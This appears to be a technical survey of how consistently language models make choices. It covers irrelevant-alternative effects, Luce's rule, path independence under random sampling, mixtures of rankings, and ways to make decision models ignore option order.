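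Models' choices can change even when the options stay the same. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product. The prompt presented the purchase either as a treat or as a practical matter. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested a treat. Neither larger size nor written reasoning reliably reduced this sensitivity, and reasoning sometimes increased it.

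The most carefully controlled test of an added option comes from classification, where one answer is correct. It uses a stricter form of IIA, due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates how this differs from α with a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important" lowers the probability of "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises that of "not very important" from 7% to 15%. The odds between them fall from 12:1 to 5:1, which violates Luce's condition. But "very important" is the most probable answer both times, so a chooser that always took the most probable answer would satisfy α here.

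In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They gave it customer messages and other short texts to classify, first with the correct label and its strongest rival as options, then with a third label added and the three labels shown in all six orders. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and repeated calls to measure how much the answers varied when the input stayed the same.

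Every kind of added label moved the odds by more than this variation, even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer, which raised the odds of the correct answer by about 10% when the new label came last and 20% when it came first. This is the reverse of an attraction effect. The typical shift in the odds grew with the number of options, reaching a factor of almost three with 255 options.

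The top choice was much more stable than the odds. On banking messages, adding an unrelated or similar label changed the top choice in 5–6% of cases, compared with 1% when the same call was repeated. In some of these cases the model may have switched to the new label, which path independence allows.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that in 22–38% of another classifier's errors on larger menus, the correct option won every pairwise question. A path-independent chooser of single options could not make such errors, because an option that beats every other in pairs must also win the full menu. Transitivity tests on pairs would not detect these errors.

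### Sensible reactions to the menu

A violation of α need not be a mistake. In Sen's best-known example, a polite guest is offered a bowl with one apple in it. The guest would like the apple but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the bowl held two apples, the guest would take one. The guest therefore takes an apple from the larger menu and refuses it from the smaller one, with the same tastes and manners in both cases.

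In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. Offered salmon or steak, he orders salmon because he doubts that the kitchen can cook a good steak. When the waiter mentions snails and frogs' legs are also available, the diner changes his order to steak. He likes neither of the new dishes, but they suggest that the restaurant has a good cook.

Like the diner, a film recommender could use the menu as evidence. If several horror films are added, it may infer that the service selected them because the user likes horror, and move another horror film to the top. Rajput and colleagues' results also show that considering all the options together can help. When they asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, its scores hardly depended on the other labels, but it picked the correct one 8.7 percentage points less often. The other labels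 may have helped the model determine how narrowly to interpret each one.

Defenders of consistency conditions can reply that the descriptions of the options are too coarse. The guest chooses between "the last apple" and nothing in one case, and between "an apple with another left over" and nothing in the other. The diner chooses first between salmon and steak from an unknown cook, then between salmon and steak from a good one. Under these descriptions, neither reverses a preference.

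Redescribing the options can be harmless, as in one of PrefGraph's results. In severe content-moderation cases, GPT-4o-mini sometimes refused to pick any of the mild actions on the menu, which the test counted as a violation. If we treat refusal as an option on every menu, the model may simply rank it above the mild actions and below the severe ones. This explanation can still be tested, because it predicts that the model will refuse whenever the menu for such a case contains only mild actions.

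If we can redescribe options without limit, however, every choice rule passes the test. Suppose we count "a chosen from {a, b}" and "a chosen from {a, b, c}" as different options. No option then appears on two menus, so no choice can contradict another. All 24 order-invariant rules for three options would pass, including the 18 that fit no ranking. If an option's description can also include its position in the list, all 46,656 rules pass, including one that always takes the middle option.

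In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, "the last apple" can count as a separate outcome, but "the apple in the middle of the list" cannot. Someone then has to judge which differences are good reasons for a preference, so the choices alone no longer show whether the chooser is consistent. Sen concluded more broadly that no condition on choices can establish consistency without reference to the chooser's aims or values.

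A tester can often change the scenario so that the reason no longer applies. If the guest knows that there are more apples in the kitchen, politeness no longer explains the refusal, and if the diner knows that the cook is excellent, the snails add no information. For the recommender, the prompt could state the user's tastes in full and say that the films were drawn at random. Valkanova and Yordanov's prompts come close to this, because they give both qualifications for every candidate and say that the two matter equally. The decoy gives the recruiter almost no information about the other candidates, and its pronoun gives none.

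## Choices sampled at random from a language model

The theorems about path independence describe choosers that give one fixed answer to each menu or list, but a language model sampled at a temperature above zero has a probability for each answer. If a model changes its choice after a split or a deletion, it may still have one stable ranking, and the change may be sampling noise. To tell whether it is noise, a tester has to know how a coherent random chooser would behave in the same test.

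### The Luce rule

The standard model of such a chooser comes from Luce, whose condition of constant odds Rajput and colleagues tested. Each option x has a positive weight w(x), and the chooser takes x from the menu A with probability

p(x, A) = w(x) / (the sum of w(y) over every y in A).

Under the Luce rule, or logit rule, the odds between two options equal the ratio of their weights, whatever else is on the menu. Conversely, according to *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), choices follow a Luce rule if every option has some chance of being chosen in every pair and the odds between two options never depend on the menu.

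*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that a language model answering with a single token uses the same formula. The model gives each token i a score uᵢ, called a logit, and samples a token with probability proportional to the weight exp(uᵢ/τ), where τ is the temperature. Halving the temperature squares every weight, which makes the favoured answers more likely. The same probabilities arise if the model adds to each score a random shock whose size is proportional to the temperature, then picks the token with the highest total.

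### Splitting a sampled choice

Suppose option *a* has weight 2, while *b* and *c* have weight 1 each. The chooser takes *a* from the full menu with probability 1/2. If it first chooses between *b* and *c*, and then between the result and *a*, it ends with *a* with probability 2/3. If it first chooses between *a* and one of the others, and then between the result and the remaining option, it has to choose *a* twice to end with it, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The choice probabilities therefore depend on the path, even though the chooser follows the Luce rule exactly at every step.

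The table shows how often a wins if these are the weights at temperature 1 and the temperature changes.

| Temperature | Direct choice | b and c meet first | a meets one rival, then the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 33.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 58.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 64.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.9% | 94.1% | 88.6% |
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

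In a direct choice, a competes against the combined weight of b and c. When a skips the first round, it competes against only one of them, so skipping always helps. Even if the tester lets each option skip the first round equally often, a wins 51.9% of the time at temperature 1, compared with 50% in a direct choice.

Very few random choosers avoid the problem. Let p be the chance that a beats b, q the chance that b beats c, and s the chance that a beats c. If a meets b first, a wins overall with probability ps. If b and c meet first, a wins with probability pq + (1 − q)s. For the two to be equal,

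s(p + q − 1) = pq.

If p and q are both strictly between 0 and 1, then pq is positive and s = pq/(p + q − 1). But pq exceeds p + q − 1 by (1 − p)(1 − q), so s would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. So among any three options, at most one pair can have an uncertain outcome. A random chooser passes only if it ranks the options with no more than two tied at any rank and breaks each tie at random.

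The calculation assumes a fresh draw in each round, as happens with separate calls to a model. A chooser that drew one ranking at the start and kept it for every round would end with the same option on every path.

Counting how often individual answers change is no better. When a, b and c have weights 2, 1 and 1, two direct choices from the full menu differ 62.5% of the time. A direct choice differs from a split choice that starts with b against c 58.3% of the time, so splitting seems to change the answer less often than repeating the same question. A rate of changed answers therefore means little without the rate for repeated calls, and even a rate below that baseline doesn't show path independence.

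### Continuous random choice

Economists studied path-independent random choice in a setting where the options are points in space, such as bundles of goods or lotteries over a fixed set of prizes. Choices from such a menu have an average. If an investor puts everything into shares half the time and everything into bonds otherwise, the average choice is a portfolio with half of each. Since the average is itself a possible option, the chooser can meet it in a later round. With m(A) for the average choice from menu A, Plott's condition becomes

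m(A ∪ B) = m({m(A), m(B)}), for menus A and B with no options in common.

*Path Independent Choices* (Kalai and Megiddo, 1978) and *On Path Independent Randomized Choice* (Machina and Parks, 1981) showed that no continuous average choice satisfies this condition. Continuity means, roughly, that a small change in an option changes the average only slightly.

For the Luce rule, Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Average choice*, give a short proof. Take three points x, y and z that are not on one line, and let m be the average choice from {x, y}. Path independence requires z to have the same probability in both procedures, so

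w(z) / (w(x) + w(y) + w(z)) = w(z) / (w(m) + w(z)).

It follows that w(m) = w(x) + w(y). As y approaches x, so does m, because it lies between them. If the weights are continuous, the equation becomes w(x) = 2w(x) in the limit, which no positive weight satisfies.

*Choice, hull, continuity and fidelity* (1988) points out that Kalai and Megiddo's impossibility result fails if the chooser may return a set rather than a single point.

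### Partial path independence

Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2018), in *On path independent stochastic choice*, found a weaker condition, partial path independence, that continuous choosers can meet. It requires m(A ∪ B) to lie on the line segment between m(A) and m(B), again for menus with no options in common. The position of m(A ∪ B) on the segment may depend on everything in A and B, rather than only on the two averages as in Plott's condition.

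Under the Luce rule, each average counts in proportion to its menu's total weight. In the earlier example, {a, b} has weight 3 and c has weight 1, so the average over all three options is three quarters of m({a, b}) plus one quarter of c. The chance of a is then 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as in a direct choice. The splitting test failed because the first-round winner entered the second round with its own weight of 2 or 1 instead of its group's weight of 3.

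They prove that an average choice comes from a Luce rule with continuous weights if and only if it satisfies partial path independence, continuity and interiority. Interiority means that every option on the menu has some influence on the average. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also derives the Luce rule for continuous average choice, but from a condition called weighted averaging.

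Random choice can be reasonable without following the Luce rule. Suppose a commuter takes a blue bus half the time and a taxi otherwise. If a red bus with the same weight is added, the Luce rule lowers the taxi's share from 1/2 to 1/3. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this kind of result, using recordings of music as his example. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would first choose between bus and taxi, and then, if taking a bus, pick one of the two at random. The taxi would keep its share of 1/2, and each bus would get 1/4.

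The odds of the blue bus against the taxi then fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which violates the Luce rule. But the commuter could be drawing from a few fixed rankings, some with the taxi on top and some with the buses. Ahn and colleagues note that random utility models in general fail partial path independence. Failing it is therefore evidence against the Luce rule, but a chooser can fail it even if every ranking it draws from is coherent.

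### From averages to a model's answers

The impossibility theorem for continuous choice doesn't apply directly to job candidates, because two candidates can't be averaged into one who enters a second round. The calculation with p, q and s covers this case, because it carries forward one sampled winner.

Partial path independence still applies to sampled choices. If each option has its own axis, the average choice is the list of choice probabilities. The condition then requires that adding options to a menu reduce the probabilities of the existing options by the same factor, which leaves their odds unchanged. For candidates, colours or film titles, it is therefore the same test as Luce's constant odds.

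When the options are numerical, such as amounts of money in several accounts, the tester can use the average choice instead of the odds. Ahn and colleagues recommend this because odds are hard to estimate from samples. If a model picks an option 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it, which makes the estimated odds against it infinite. Luce thought that a reliable test would need several thousand observations. An average of bounded quantities has a bounded sampling error, although on large menus different choice probabilities can produce the same average. For an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can inspect, the tester can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

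### Constant odds between investments

The logit formula fits any set of positive probabilities on a single prompt, because the scores can be chosen to match them. A model can therefore fit the formula without being coherent. To test for coherence, we can check whether the difference between two options' scores stays the same from one prompt to the next.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested this on twelve models available in June 2026. Each option was an investment with an expected return of 2% to 18% and a standard deviation of 10% to 55%. The models replied with one letter at temperature 1, without reasoning first. The researchers read the logits of the seven open-weight models. For the five commercial models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers or used those supplied by the provider. They combined the results from both layouts of each pair so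 that any constant bonus for position cancelled out.

A set of three pairs passed the transitivity test if the more probable options in all three fitted one ranking. The test covered only sets in which the first two comparisons formed a chain. The share that passed ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The few cycles found in the open-weight models can't be sampling noise, because no answers were sampled from those models.

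To test whether the odds between two investments stayed constant, they added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. If the odds changed by a factor of r, in either direction, the comparison scored 2/(1 + r). A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0.5 means that the odds tripled or fell to a third. No model scored close to 1 throughout. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, a factor of about 1.2.

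This score penalises decisive models. The researchers also estimated each model's scale, which is how much its log-odds change when one investment improves by the equivalent of one percentage point of return. The table lists the open-weight models in order of scale.

| Model | Scale | Score for constant odds | Score for treating identical options alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.920 | 0.836 |
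| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.824 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.763 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.797 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.644 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.322 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.122 | 0.000 |

The score for constant odds falls steadily as the scale rises, except in Gemma 2. This would happen even if a third option shifted the difference in utility between the other two by the same amount in every model, because a larger scale turns the same shift into a larger change in odds. The researchers suggest that position bias makes the odds fragile, since models with low scores in the last column also tend to have low scores for constant odds. But scale affects both scores in the same way, so it could explain much of that association. Dividing each shift in log-odds by the model's scale would make the models easier to compare.

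A large change in odds also doesn't always change the choice. If odds of 1,000 to 1 fall by a factor of 15, they are still about 67 to 1, and the model makes the same choice almost every time. The researchers conclude that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not, and that this instability matters only when a model is nearly indifferent between the options.

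### Cycles and mixtures of rankings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* addresses the sampling-noise objection more directly. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

Suppose a model has one score for each item, and each choice between two items adds random noise from the same distribution to both scores. Its choice probabilities then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z.

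The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of this on average. They then simulated 1,000 data sets in which one item's chance of beating another depended only on the gap between their overall win rates. Each simulated pair had as many answers as the real one, so the simulations had similar sampling noise. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases, and remained so when the researchers analysed each wording and presentation order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

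Violating strong stochastic transitivity rules out a single set of scores with equal noise on every item, but a single ranking with unequal noise can also violate it. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows unequal noise. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 10 for x and 0.1 for the others. Then x beats y 54% of the time and y beats z almost always, but x beats z only 58% of the time, which is a violation even though the averages form a consistent ranking. A real cycle in the majority choices, like the one in the sacrifice example, is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because unequal noise of this kind can't produce it.

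To explain the cycles, the researchers fitted a mixture in which the language model randomly draws one of up to five sets of scores before each comparison. It then chooses by the logit rule for those scores, or sometimes picks either option with equal probability. The researchers tested the fit by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the answers. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

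The effective number of score sets, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had the maximum. Factual questions also produced several sets, so several sets don't necessarily mean several systems of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among US cities in two of its sets and 41st in the dominant one. The researchers attribute this to confusion about particular items.

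The mixture also doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number was 1.00, but the models' answers violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulations did. One set of scores can't produce such violations. The researchers also say they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated between items, and that they have no evidence beyond the choice data to confirm the fitted rankings.

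Reasoning is one plausible source of a mixture of rankings. A model that reasons before answering samples a line of argument, and its answer depends on which one it sampled. But it writes a new argument for every pair, so the arguments for different pairs may not reflect the same few rankings.

### How strong a cycle can a mixture explain?

*Multiple latent orderings* uses "random utility" to mean one set of scores plus independent noise. Economists use the term more broadly. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) defines a random utility model by a probability distribution over strict rankings that is the same for every menu. An option's chance of being chosen is the chance of drawing a ranking that puts it above everything else on the menu. The mixture and the Luce rule are both random utility models in this sense.

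Such a model can produce cycles, but only weak ones. A strict ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps "a over b, b over c, c over a". The probabilities of the three steps therefore add up to at most 2, an average of two thirds per step. Three equally likely rankings, abc, bca and cab, reach this limit. If a language model followed each step of the cycle 90% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

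*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested this limit along with weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the majority choices fit a ranking. Neither condition implies the other. The three rankings just mentioned satisfy the limit but give a majority cycle. If a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 90% and a beats c 60%, the majority choices fit a ranking, but the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a add up to 2.2, which exceeds the limit.

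The study collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found only 11 violations, all in versions tuned for chat or instructions. Each set had five gambles, and with up to five options, any choices that stay within the limit on cycles can be explained by a mixture of rankings. With more options, a mixture has to meet further conditions.

### Drawing one ranking or collecting every winner

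Every path-independent choice of sets can also be described by several rankings, but a chooser of sets collects the top item of each ranking, while a model that samples draws one ranking and returns only its top item. In the earlier worked example, with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, the collector ends with {a, c} however the tester splits the full menu. A sampler that is equally likely to draw either ranking returns a or c with equal probability and never returns b.

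If the sampler chooses from {a, b} first, it returns a or b with equal probability, then makes a fresh draw to choose between the winner and c. The final choice is c with probability 1/2, a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 1/4. Splitting the choice can therefore make the sampler pick an option that neither ranking puts first on the full menu. The collector avoids this because it carries each ranking's favourite into the next round.

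Random choice is regular if adding options never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, a condition Rubinstein and Salant call monotonicity for shuffled lists. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* proves that a rule that returns non-empty shortlists is path independent if and only if some way of randomly drawing one option from each shortlist makes the resulting choice regular.

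A tester could therefore present each menu many times, collect every option the model returns from it, and check the resulting sets for path independence. If the model drew a strict ranking from a fixed list each time and returned its top option, the sets would pass. With the logit formula, every option has some chance of being chosen, so with enough answers the collected set is the whole menu and the model can't fail the test. With few answers, rare options may be missing by chance. Some samplers discard the least likely tokens before drawing, but then the collected set depends on the cut-off.

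### Choosing a statistic

Suppose a model draws the ranking a, b, c 40% of the time, b, c, a 30% and c, b, a 30%. Its most common answer from the full menu is a, at 40%. If the tester removes c, the most common answer becomes b, at 60%. Removing a rejected option has changed the most common answer, although the model draws from the same three rankings throughout. But neither a nor b has become less probable, so the choices are regular.

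The table shows how the possible statistics treat two kinds of coherent random chooser.

| What the tester compares | Luce rule | Fixed mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| An option's share of wins in direct and split choices | Fails with three or more options | Can fail |
| The odds between two options on different menus | Passes | Can fail |
| The most probable option on different menus | Passes | Can fail |
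| Whether adding options raises an existing option's probability | Passes | Passes |

The best statistic for testing whether a model has one stable ranking is its most probable choice from each menu. Using this statistic turns random answers into a choice function, so the original theorems apply, and a Luce chooser passes the test. When a menu is split and the choice is made in rounds, the tester should carry forward the most probable winner of each round instead of a single sampled winner. Near-ties require many samples. If the model chooses one of two options 55% of the time, it takes about 400 answers for that share to be two standard errors from even.

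If the model's most probable choices fail the coherence test, the next step is to check regularity, which requires that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. A clear violation rules out every fixed mixture of rankings, including the Luce rule, so sampling noise can no longer explain the failure. The decoy effect in Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment is such a violation. Passing is weak evidence of coherent preferences, because a chooser that picks uniformly at random also passes.

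When a model answers with one token, finding its most probable option at temperature zero takes little compute. This method is less reliable when the model reasons first, because the model follows a single line of reasoning, built from the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the answer that most sampled lines of reasoning reach. For a reasoning model, the tester has to sample complete answers and count them.

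## Decision models built to ignore option order

A decision model avoids the problem of sampled reasoning because it generates no text. It reads a question and a set of options, then returns a probability for each option after one pass through the network. The most probable option counts as its answer. Developers use these models for small, frequent choices, such as where to send a document or which tool an agent should call next. One example is Jev, which Rajput and colleagues tested by adding irrelevant labels. Another is OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it answers up to ten times faster than the same model does through the company's general-purpose interface.

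Most decision models still receive their options as a list. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order affects ten of these models, then compared eight ways of reducing the effect. Their questions have right answers, so the tests measured reliability rather than preference. The results are still relevant to preferences because some of the remedies make a model order invariant regardless of what it has learned.

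### Accuracy in the worst order

A question counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that produce different answers. The flip rate measures order invariance more closely, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in every order is order-invariant and has a flip rate of zero, yet its worst-case accuracy is also zero.

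Ten options have 3,628,800 orders, far too many to test. For a question with K options, Liu and colleagues used K orders that form a Latin square, in which every option appears exactly once in every position. One Latin square for four options is (a, b, c, d), (b, d, a, c), (c, a, d, b) and (d, c, b, a). A model can answer correctly in all K orders and still fail in another, so the method overstates worst-case accuracy. Liu and colleagues also ran the model Kev 4B on all 24 orders of 300 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its worst-case accuracy over all 24 orders was 5.3 points lower than over the Latin squares.

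This gap also shows that Kev violated partition independence on about 16 of the 300 questions, provided that it answers identical requests identically. A partition-independent chooser takes the top-ranked option or, if several tie for the top, whichever of them comes first or last. Every option comes first once and last once in a Latin square, so any tie at the top would change the answer. If the answer stays the same throughout the square, there is no tie at the top, and no other order can change the answer. On those roughly 16 questions, Kev was right in all four orders of the square but wrong in some other order.

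### How much the ten models lost

On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. The Decisions API fell from 56.2% to 35.1%. Mammoth, an open model with 27 billion parameters, lost the least, falling from 77.3% to 66.9%. Size helped only a little, since d3-nano, with 2.2 billion parameters, lost 3 points more than Mammoth.

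Accuracy losses were larger on longer menus. In CLINC150, the model matches a user's request to an intent from a menu. The Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy when the menu had 4 options and 44.2% when it had all 151. On a similar test, Intern-Decision 4B kept 96.8% with 4 options and 7.5% with 60.

Part of this decline comes from the measure, because a larger menu is tested in more orders and so gives a model more chances to fail. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would get 96% of questions right in all 4 orders tested for a menu of 4, but only 22% in all 151 tested for a menu of 151. The flip rate, which doesn't have this problem, was 13.5% for the Decisions API with 151 options.

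However, order sensitivity grows with the number of options. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) compared each question's original option order with a single shuffle, regardless of how many options it had. On banking requests, the shuffle changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers with 2 options and 17.0% with 20. They also measured the model's certainty by scoring each option alone. For questions with 20 options, the shuffle changed more than a third of answers when the leading option had less than 80% of the probability, and 7% when it had at least 99.9%. Uncertain cases were more common with longer lists of options.

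When Huang and colleagues left the three highest-scoring options in place and rearranged only the other 17, 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed, almost as many as the 17.8% that changed in a full shuffle. Near-ties between the leading options don't explain all of these changes, because rearranging the lower options wouldn't affect a choice made from a ranking with ties.

Losses also accumulate over a series of choices. Liu and colleagues tested models on 190 web-navigation tasks with at least five steps, counting a model as successful up to a given step only if it had made every choice correctly. Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. Eight of the ten models kept less than half by the fifth step. By the tenth, two different option orders led the most robust model to different sequences of actions 46.6% of the time, and the other nine models more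 than half the time.

The prompt at each step showed the correct earlier actions, so one mistake could not lead the model to the wrong page. Most of Mammoth's decline comes from simple accumulation, since keeping 88.8% at each of five independent steps would leave 55%. In real use, an earlier choice also changes which options come later.

### Remedies that leave some order dependence

To compare the remedies fairly, Liu and colleagues trained one small model, based on Qwen3-1.7B, and applied each remedy to it or to a copy trained on the same data. Without a remedy, the model averaged 67.9% accuracy over seven test sets, and its worst-case accuracy was 10.4 points lower.

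Calibration adjusts the model's probabilities after it has answered. One version estimates how much the model favours each position by asking 5% of the questions in several orders, then divides that preference out of the probabilities for the other questions. Another fits a separate temperature for each position. Neither reduced the loss, and the first increased it. Both apply the same correction to every question, so Liu and colleagues infer that most of the order dependence varies between questions. Yin and colleagues' colour experiment also suggests this, because the position a model favoured depended on how good the colours were.

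Another approach is to shuffle the training data so that each question appears in a new order on every pass. Two passes reduced the loss to 9.8 points, and four reduced it to 9.5. Four passes in a fixed order raised it to 14.2, so shuffling helped, but repetition undid most of the gain. On the test sets least like the training data, average accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.1% after four shuffled passes.

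A third approach is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities, much as Mazeika and colleagues average two orders to estimate utilities. Averaging over every order would eliminate order dependence, but there are too many orders for this to be practical. Averaging eight random orders left a loss of 3.5 points and took eight times the computation.

### Remedies that remove it

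Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, first has the model answer a yes-or-no question about each option alone and keeps the few that score highest, normally at least three. It ranks these by score, then has the model compare them in every rotation of that ranking, so that each appears in every position once. Neither stage uses the original order. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Runoff used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as the unmodified model.

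Separate encoding turns the question and each option into vectors in separate passes, then picks the option whose vector is most similar to the question's. It is order invariant but less accurate, because the network processes each option without the question. Asked which item does not belong in the family of electromagnetic waves, the model chose X-rays instead of sound. On 205 negated questions like this one, it was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model.

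Tree attention processes the question and all the options in a single pass, but keeps each option's representation independent of the other options. In an ordinary language model, the internal representation of each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the third option's representation contains information about the first two, while the first option's contains nothing about the others. Tree attention uses an attention mask to let an option's tokens draw only on the question and on earlier tokens of the same option. The position numbers also restart for each option, so every option is numbered as if it came immediately after the question.

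| Remedy | Average accuracy | Loss in the worst case | Median time with 151 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 41 ms |
| Dividing out position preference | 67.9% | 12.5 points | Same as none |
| Separate temperature for each position | 68.0% | 10.4 points | Same as none |
| Shuffled training data, two passes | 68.6% | 9.8 points | Same as none |
| Averaging eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 268 ms |
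| Runoff | 68.5% | 0 | 2,768 ms |
| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 0 | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, also used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 44 ms |

Each training step took about 1.2 times as long with tree attention and 3.1 times as long with separate encoding. On long documents, tree attention took 598 milliseconds per question, compared with 413 for the unmodified model. A larger version with 4 billion parameters scored 74.3% in any order. A released model of similar size, d3-mini, averaged 78.9% but fell to 72.7% in the worst case.

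Tree attention needs both the mask and the shared positions to ignore option order. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, trained versions of Gemma 3 1B with one, both or neither. Reordering the options changed 8.3% of answers in the ordinary model, 3.8% with the mask alone, 12.2% with shared positions alone and 0.1% with both. Liu and colleagues also found changed answers, in at most 0.06% of pairs of orders, and traced them to numerical rounding.

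### Order invariance from a mask

Liu and colleagues added tree attention after training, without changing the network's weights, and the worst-case loss fell from 10.4 points to zero. The model's order invariance therefore came entirely from the attention mask. A network with random weights would also be order invariant under the same mask.

Finding that a model ignores option order is therefore informative when the model could have answered differently, as an ordinary language model could. With tree attention, the finding only confirms that the mask works. The mask is still useful for studying preferences because it guarantees that each menu has one answer, as a choice function requires.

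### Whether the rest of the menu matters

Some designs also guarantee path independence. If an option's score depends only on the question and the option itself, the scores put all possible options in one ranking, and the model picks the highest-ranked option on any menu. By the theorem for single choices, the model is path independent, provided that a fixed rule breaks ties and the question stays the same in every round. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Jeva* that other options can change the probabilities in such a model but can't reverse its preference between two options that stay on the menu.

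Liu and colleagues' version of tree attention doesn't meet this condition. It scores option a on menu S as

score(a, S) = τ · cos(W₁ r(S), W₂ h(a)),

where h(a) is the option's representation, r(S) is the representation of a "read-out" token at the end of the prompt, W₁, W₂ and τ are learned, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The mask makes h(a) independent of the other options. But the read-out token attends to all of them, so r(S) depends on the whole menu. It also sits after the longest option, so a longer option can change its position number. Adding an option can therefore turn r(S) away from one option and towards another. The study's measures compare answers across orders rather than across menus, so they don't show how often this changes a choice.

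Li and Wang give an example of such a reversal in Jeva, their own order-invariant model. Jeva encodes options separately, but adds some information from all of them to the request's vector before scoring any. Suppose the request's vector starts as (1, 0), and options A and B are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). An option's score is the dot product of its vector with the request's, so A and B both start with 0.8.

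The next menu adds C, at (0.6, 0.8), to A and B. Reading the menu moves the request vector slightly towards the options on it. The second coordinates of A and B cancel out, so C tilts the vector upwards and the model chooses A. If the third option is instead D, at (0.6, −0.8), the vector tilts downwards and the model chooses B. The model doesn't choose the third option in either case, and the order of the options never affects the choice.

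This reversal violates irrelevance of rejected options, because removing the losing third option leaves the same pair, {A, B}, in both cases. Li and Wang designed Jeva to allow such reversals because they want its judgement to depend on the alternatives, as the restaurant diner's does.

Runoff can fail in a similar way. If it shortlists the top three options and the tester removes the third, the fourth takes its place. Because the model compares the shortlisted options side by side, adding the fourth option can change which of the first two it chooses.

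| Design | Order invariant | Score independent of the other options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision model reading a list | No | No |
| Averaging over every order | Yes | No |
| Runoff | Yes | No |
| Jeva | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues' tree attention | Yes | No |
| Amit's mask, with a separate score for each option | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues' separate encoding | Yes | Yes |
| One yes-or-no question per option | Yes | Yes |

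A "no" in the last column means that the design doesn't guarantee path independence, but a trained model might still be path independent on the menus a tester tries.

Amit's design is close to Liu and colleagues', but it computes each option's score from that option's own representation, without a read-out token that attends to all the options. The other options affect an option's probability only when the model converts scores to probabilities, which doesn't change the ranking. A model can also choose a set of options path-independently by taking every option whose "yes" probability exceeds one half, since whether it includes an option doesn't depend on the others.

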